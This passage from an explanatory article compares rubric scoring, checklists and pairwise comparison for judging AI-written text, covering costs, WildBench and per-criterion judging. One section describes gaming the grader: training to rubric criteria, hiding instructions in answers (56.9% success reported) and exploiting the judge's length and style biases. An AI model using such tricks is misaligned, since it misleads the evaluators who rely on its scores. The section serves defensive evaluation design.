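Human time is a larger expense. At the lawyers' median speeds, scoring three responses with a rubric takes about 14 minutes, while comparing all three pairs takes 6. Pairwise comparison loses this advantage as responses are added, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. With six responses, both methods take about 28 minutes. With 22, rubrics take 1.7 hours and comparing every pair takes 7.4 hours. Comparing 21 responses with one baseline takes only 40 minutes, but that brings back the problems of choosing a baseline.

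These times don't include writing the rubrics. A rubric for one prompt is worth writing when many systems answer that prompt or when a developer tests the same system many times.

### Training to the list

Once developers know the criteria, they can train a model to meet them without improving anything else. A model trained on the library checklist might add "the children's room will open later" to every summary of a reopening. Training on rubric scores is already common. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* does it to improve research plans. The plans can get better, but scores on the training rubrics are no longer independent evidence that they have.

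A text can also be written to manipulate the grader directly. *SoK* reports that attacks using instructions hidden in answers succeeded an average of 56.9% of the time against graders that used rubrics. It also found that comparison was more resistant to attacks that use fixed phrases to raise the score of almost any text.

Developers can also train for win rates, by teaching a model the length and style that win more of the judge's comparisons. In both cases, the best protection is a test that the developer hasn't trained on. For rubrics, this means keeping some prompts and their criteria private and having people look for texts that score well but read badly.

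### Giving the comparison judge a checklist

The simplest way to combine rubrics with comparisons is to show the judge a checklist before it compares two answers. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* with eight judge models on 885 pairs of answers. Six of the eight did worst without a checklist.

They also tried using a checklist only when a judge gave inconsistent verdicts after comparing a pair ten times without one. This significantly improved accuracy in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When judges scored single answers, the selective approach brought no significant improvement in any combination. None of the six ways of writing checklists was best for every judge and task. Since Yorke's rerun changed about a fifth of outcomes, mostly close ones, using checklists selectively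 could direct the extra effort to the comparisons that need it most.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of five to ten questions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the checklists, and people reviewed them. The checklist for a poetic essay about the G20 summit has questions about whether the essay has more than 1,200 words, includes ancient Indian historical references and uses beautiful language. The last question is subjective even though it has a yes-or-no answer.

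The judge uses the checklist to analyse both answers, then chooses one of five labels. The candidate scores 1 if its answer is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 if tied, -0.5 if slightly worse and -1 if much worse. WildBench repeats this with three baselines of different strengths (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B) and averages the results. A candidate that ties with GPT-4 Turbo, slightly beats Haiku and clearly beats Llama scores (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.5. Using several baselines makes it less likely that a candidate will win or lose every comparison.

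WildBench also adjusts for length by turning a slight win into a tie when the winning response is longer by more than a user-chosen number of characters. Unlike style control, this rule needs no regression, but it can cancel a win even when the extra text made the response better.

Lin and colleagues provide a version that needs a third as many judgments, in which the judge uses the same checklist to score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. Among top models, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena's ratings, compared with 0.98 for the three-baseline comparison and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. It may be good enough for ranking models that differ this much. In both versions the final score comes from the judge's overall opinion, not from adding up the checklist answers, so a developer who wants pass rates for each question has to collect them separately.

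### Comparing one criterion at a time

A more detailed way to combine rubrics with pairwise comparison is to have the judge pick the better answer on each criterion. For the library summaries, the judge would choose the plain one on accuracy and the fluent one on readability, a split that a single verdict would hide.

*CriterAlign* found that comparing two answers directly on each criterion worked better than scoring them separately and comparing the scores. Its best system also removed criteria whose verdicts changed with the order of the answers, and used guidance based on human preferences. It predicted people's choices between pieces of code 66.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for the best method that scored each piece separately. The improvement came from all these changes together, and results may differ for prose.

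*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) similarly found that experts agreed with each other more when they compared two paintings on a quality than when they scored each one, and that the gain in agreement was greatest for the vaguest qualities. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) uses one rubric both to score single texts and to determine which of two is preferred.

Zhong and colleagues produce a ranking and a set of criterion scores separately. For the ranking, their judge compares each pair of hypothesis sets in both orders, and they fit the averaged verdicts with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that treats ties as a separate outcome. The judge also scores each set on the six criteria, which shows whether a model's ideas are, for example, well supported but too similar to each other. These scores don't explain why a model lost a particular comparison, because the judge produces them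 separately from its verdicts.

### Matching the method to the task

The best choice depends mainly on whether someone can state the requirements in advance and whether a failure matters even when the other text is worse.

| Feature of the task | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text must stick to a source | Claim check | It identifies each unsupported statement |
| The request has several explicit requirements | Checklist | Each answer shows whether the text met one of them |
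| Failures differ greatly in seriousness | Weighted rubric | A dangerous error can cost more than a missing detail |
| Quality is mostly a matter of taste | Comparison, checked against readers | People may recognize the better text without being able to list why |
| Two versions are close in quality | Direct comparison, with reasons for each criterion | Separate scores may miss small differences |
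| A text must meet a minimum standard | Checklist or rubric with a pass mark | Beating a bad text isn't enough |

One task often needs more than one of these methods. *MDSEval* (2025), a benchmark for summaries of conversations with images, compares summaries on coverage, coherence and other qualities but checks faithfulness separately, because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on the other summary. A news publisher could do the same by rejecting summaries with unsupported claims and then comparing the rest for readability. In the library example, the fluent summary would be rejected at the first step, and its developer would know that the claim about the national grant was the reason.
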